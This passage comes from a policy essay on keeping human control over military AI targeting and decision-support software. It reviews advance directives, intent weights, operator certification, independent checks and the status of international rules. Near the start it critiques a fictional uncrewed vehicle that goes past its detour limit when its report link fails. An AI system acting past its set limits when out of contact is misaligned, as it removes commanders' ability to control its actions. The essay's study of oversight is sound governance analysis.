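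Hepworth and colleagues think direct control defeats the purpose of autonomous systems because it gives up their speed and often needs a continuous radio link that an enemy can jam. They propose extending mission command to machines instead. The commander would state the purpose, the limits and the events that require a report, and the machine would work out how to do the job.

They illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle goes ahead anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards. A sensible human driver would probably have done the same, but the limit stopped applying as soon as the link failed. This is harmless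 in an ambulance, but a targeting limit that software may relax whenever it can't reach anyone would protect few people.

Hepworth and colleagues also want accountability to rest on controls across the whole unit rather than on one operator. This approach is closer to how armed forces work, but after the Minab strike many people shared the fault and none has publicly answered for it.

### An advance directive for one night

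In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) introduced the term used in the title and proposed a more formal instrument, the advance control directive. She was concerned with systems that people cannot follow in real time because there are too many of them, they act too fast, or they do so little for so long that people's attention drifts.

Devitt models her proposal on advance care directives, which appeared in the 1970s so that patients could decide ahead of time to refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. A commander's directive would similarly settle what a system may do when the commander cannot decide each action. Devitt wrote about autonomous systems, including weapons, but a headquarters could use the same method for software that only makes recommendations.

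Suppose a brigade must hold a river crossing from ten at night until four in the morning. Enemy rocket launchers can fire and drive off within minutes. The brigade's software steers surveillance drones, looks for launchers and recommends strikes to a duty officer.

1. Three weeks earlier, the commander sits down with a lawyer, an intelligence officer and people who know the software. They run simulated nights, slowing down the busy minutes until they can follow each recommendation and speeding through the quiet hours.
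2. They record what they learn about the software. It does well on clear nights, for example, but mistakes lorries for launchers in fog.
3. The commander sets limits. The software may recommend rocket launchers inside a marked area between ten and four, and never buildings or people. Two different kinds of sensor must agree before a launcher goes on the list.
4. The commander states priorities. Protecting the crossing matters more than destroying launchers, and the duty officer must hold fire if there are civilians within 300 metres.
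5. The team decides what suspends the permission: fog, two false detections in an hour, or a lost link to headquarters. If the link fails, the drones keep watching but the software recommends nothing.
6. They write down who answers for what. The supplier answers for the functions it designed, the duty officer for each approval and the commander for the directive.
7. They try the directive on simulated nights that they did not use in writing it, and the commander signs it.
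8. On the night, fog comes down at a quarter past one and the software stops recommending. The staff search by hand until it clears. The next day they compare the software's records with what happened and revise the directive.

Suppose that a launcher stops under a road bridge where families are sheltering from the rain, that none of the sensors can detect them, and that nobody had thought about bridges when writing the directive. The safest default is to send anything the directive doesn't cover to a person for a longer look, but this takes time. If the software detects 60 possible launchers during the night and the directive covers 80 per cent of them, the other 12 need a longer look. At ten minutes each, they take one officer two hours. If the directive covers only 40 per cent, the other 36 take six hours, which is the whole night. A directive therefore saves time only if its writers foresee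 most of what happens. The default also would not help with the bridge unless somebody had set the software to treat bridges as unfamiliar.

Devitt acknowledges much evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and end-of-life decisions are rarely simple. She replies that developers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement as a patient might. The enemy, however, can still change its mind. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

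Another of her medical comparisons is more useful. A patient's consent counts for little if the doctor left out important facts. Similarly, a commander who signs a directive based on partial information has not really made the decision. A supplier that withholds its test results could therefore undermine the whole process.

### Setting priorities before the software ranks anything

A directive is one way to let people make choices before software has narrowed the options. Bode warns that a person placed only at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and points to life-cycle models, in which people exercise control during development, testing and later evaluation as well as at the moment of use.

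*Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article by Elise Annett and James Giordano in Breaking Defense, goes further and proposes translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights inside the software. They call the standard answer, human approval of each lethal action, "as obvious as it is wrong", because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets before a human is asked to approve the lethal action. They argue that approving every intermediate step would be too slow.

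A simple example shows what such a weight does. Plan A takes four hours and would cost about six casualties. Plan B takes ten hours and would cost about two. Let *w* be the number of hours the commander would wait to avoid one casualty, and let the software rank plans by

cost = hours + *w* × casualties

Plan A's total penalty is then 4 + 6*w* and Plan B's is 10 + 2*w*, so Plan B ranks first whenever *w* is above 1.5. If the supplier left *w* at 1, every staff that used the default would see Plan A at the top, which is faster but has more casualties. A commander who sets *w* deliberately is deciding how all later plans will be ranked.

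Annett and Giordano's own mathematics is harder to use. They describe a system's behaviour as a mixture of frequencies, with the commander's intent among the slow ones and reactions to local events among the fast ones. A weighting function would strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. They report no trial and don't explain how a staff would turn an order such as "protect the port" into frequencies. They also use the same symbol for the system's resulting behaviour in one place and for supervisory constraints in another.

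Any such scheme requires someone to turn intentions into numbers, and a commander may approve the translation without understanding it. Showing the commander how the ranking changes under several weights would help and wouldn't take long.

### Tested uses and certified operators

The proposals in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, CSET, 2025) need no new technology. They address brittleness and the tendency of organisations to use a tool, because it is easy to use, for jobs it was never meant to do.

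Commanders would authorise a system for a stated time, place and purpose, and prepare their forces to adjust its settings when conditions or the acceptable risk change. Operators would train on the system's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination. Units would renew their certification regularly, sharing performance figures with data scientists and testers. A responsible AI officer in each unit would record the system's flaws and users' mistakes and report them upwards, much as the services already report accidents. *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, an earlier CSET paper, proposes involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on.

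The evidence for training is indirect. West Point cadets resisted wrong AI advice better than the public did, but nobody tested whether training was the reason. The case for limiting a system to tested conditions is stronger, since Maven's early models did badly in unfamiliar terrain. But it is hard to tell when conditions have changed, because a model's confidence score may not fall when they do. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when the objects in view are cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

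Certification also has to keep up with the software. If a supplier issues a new version every 90 days and a unit needs two weeks to test it and requalify its operators, the unit spends about a sixth of its time using either the old version or one it hasn't certified. A commander in a war will be tempted to skip the two weeks. Testing only the changed functions would shorten the delay, but it can miss problems that the changes cause elsewhere in the system.

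### Checks that use different data

Reviewers who rely on the same database inherit its errors, so a useful check needs another source. A separate team could examine each site using recent imagery, public maps and local websites before seeing its label in the target folder. In Minab, the school's website would have given such a team a good reason to stop the strike.

Checking every target this way may take too many people, but a random sample can show whether a list is safe to use. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are out of date. A team that checks 50 at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If it checks 150, the chance rises to about 96 per cent. At half an hour each, 150 checks take 75 hours, which a headquarters has time for before a planned war. If the team finds one bad entry, the commander should hold the list back until somebody has checked the rest,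 because the other 19 would still be unidentified.

This works poorly for a vehicle that appeared five minutes ago and has no public record. An enemy can also plant false information online. Searching for a site on a commercial service might reveal interest in it, but armed forces can reduce that risk by downloading maps and images of the whole region in advance.

### Slowing down

Some people would limit the pace of the work. A headquarters could require a minimum review time for each kind of target, or cap the number of strikes one officer may approve in an hour. Both rules directly address rushed approval, but they don't guarantee that the officer uses the time well. No published experiment has compared such limits in a working headquarters.

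*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article by Brian Hudson, proposes that when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system involved should be suspended from comparable missions. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team with an "error budget" stops releasing new features once failures pass an agreed level. The suspension would stop a staff from repeating the same error on many more targets. An independent review of the data and the approvals would follow, along with a public explanation of the system's part in the harm.

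Hudson doesn't say who would judge whether the evidence is credible. An enemy might fabricate an incident to get a useful system switched off, and the suspension could be dangerous for a staff that has given up its older tools. A narrower pause, covering only targets that depend on the same database or model, would disrupt operations less and still contain the error.

The military objection to delay is serious because an enemy launcher that escapes may fire again and kill soldiers or civilians, and a force that reacts slowly leaves the initiative to its opponent. Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that the advantage is shifting to whoever can act coherently "at computational speed". She would still keep a human in the loop for decisions that commit a force or risk escalation, and have people only supervise where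 tempo matters more.

The usual reply is that speed is of little use if the target is wrong. A strike on a furniture lorry wastes a missile and may kill the driver. How well this answers the objection depends on the target. In an invented example, software recommends 100 strikes on launchers, but ten of the vehicles are lorries. A ten-minute check would catch eight of the ten mistakes, but 27 of the 90 real launchers would drive away in the meantime.

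| | Real targets hit | Real targets that escape | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers, no check | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Launchers, ten-minute check | 63 | 27 | 2 |
| Fixed buildings, ten-minute check | 90 | 0 | 2 |

For launchers, the check prevents eight wrong strikes and lets 27 launchers escape. It saves lives overall only if a wrong strike kills more than about 3.4 times (27 ÷ 8) as many people as an escaped launcher goes on to kill. A commander can't use this calculation to decide whether to check, because the law requires feasible checks whatever the result, but the objection clearly matters for launchers, while it hardly matters for buildings. Setting a long minimum review for fixed targets and a short one for moving targets would therefore keep most of the benefit while slowing strikes only modestly.

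The risk of escalation is another reason for delay. In a crisis between nuclear powers, each side may hurry because it expects the other to, and both could be safer if neither did. However, a joint limit on the speed of decisions would be very hard to verify, since no inspector can see how long a foreign staff spent on a decision.

### Features from suppliers and reviews after strikes

Armed forces could use their contracts to require suppliers to include features that prevent civilian harm. A screen could show when somebody last verified a site, how far it is from the nearest school or clinic, and which evidence contradicts the site's label. The software could also log how long each reviewer looked and what they opened.

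People can ignore a warning, as officials reportedly did before the Minab strike. A stronger design would block approval of any target whose record is more than, say, a year old until a named officer updates the record or explains in writing why the strike should go ahead. If blocks were too frequent, officers would learn to type the same excuse every time. Suppliers would also charge for adding such features, and there is no public evidence yet on how much harm the features prevent.

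Those features operate before a strike, and a force can learn whether they are effective only by finding out what its weapons hit. According to Hudson, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends reviews after military action, and retesting or suspending an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality. These reviews give analysts feedback that targeting normally lacks, and give commanders the real error rates they need to set limits.

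Recorded error rates depend on how thoroughly investigators look for civilian harm. If only one wrong strike in five is discovered, a recorded error rate of 1 per cent means a true rate of 5 per cent. Investigators often cannot reach the site, and a command that investigates itself has an interest in finding nothing. A rule that withdrew the software from a unit after it admitted a mistake would strengthen that interest. An outside body with access to the records and a duty to interview survivors should therefore decide whether civilians died.

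### What states had accepted by late 2026

States have agreed to many principles that cover decision support, but almost none of the texts is a treaty.

| Text | Does it cover decision-support systems? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes, through duties on the people who use them | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Largely not; it governs weapons | Inside the Pentagon |
| Pentagon AI ethics principles, 2020 | Yes | As internal policy, in general terms |
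| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes | No; a political commitment |
| UK principles, 2022, and defence AI rules, 2024 | Yes | The 2024 rules do, inside the Ministry of Defence |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | No |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | Yes | No |
| UN weapons convention mandate, November 2026 | No; autonomous weapons only | States have yet to decide |

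The American principles require personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care, and to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Congress may add something more specific through the House Armed Services Committee's clause on decision support, which was part of an annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

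NATO's principles include lawfulness, accountability, traceability and reliability, and each member is left to apply them. Devitt called the strategy containing them the strongest international commitment of its kind at the time of her writing. The British principles start with "human-centricity", which means weighing a system's effects on people throughout its life. Neither set specifies how long an officer must look at a recommendation or what evidence the officer must see.

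The United States drafted the Political Declaration in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. American policy has since moved away from such declarations. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed another set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

The same change happened at the UN. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and of "the systems they enable", a phrase broad enough to include a planning assistant. The United States voted for it. A year later 167 states backed a follow-up resolution, and the United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi as the five that voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use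 of AI*, the United States opposed the follow-up for fear of starting down a path towards global governance.

The follow-up resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of this kind to deal directly with decision support. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed Maven and software that recommends courses of action. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia opposed anything binding, the United States did not attend, and participants agreed only that they wanted to keep talking.

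The General Assembly has been more definite about nuclear weapons. In a 2025 resolution, it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution covers the command system as well as the weapon, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone further and attracted more attention. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, ended a review conference without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties promised instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of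 treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), an expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it binds them. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding text. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for meaningful human control.

Unless the drafters extend the new instrument beyond autonomous weapons, it will not cover software that selects a target and waits for an officer to approve it with a click. A strict treaty limited to autonomous weapons could even give armed forces a reason to keep a very brief approval step, because that step would exempt the system from the rules.
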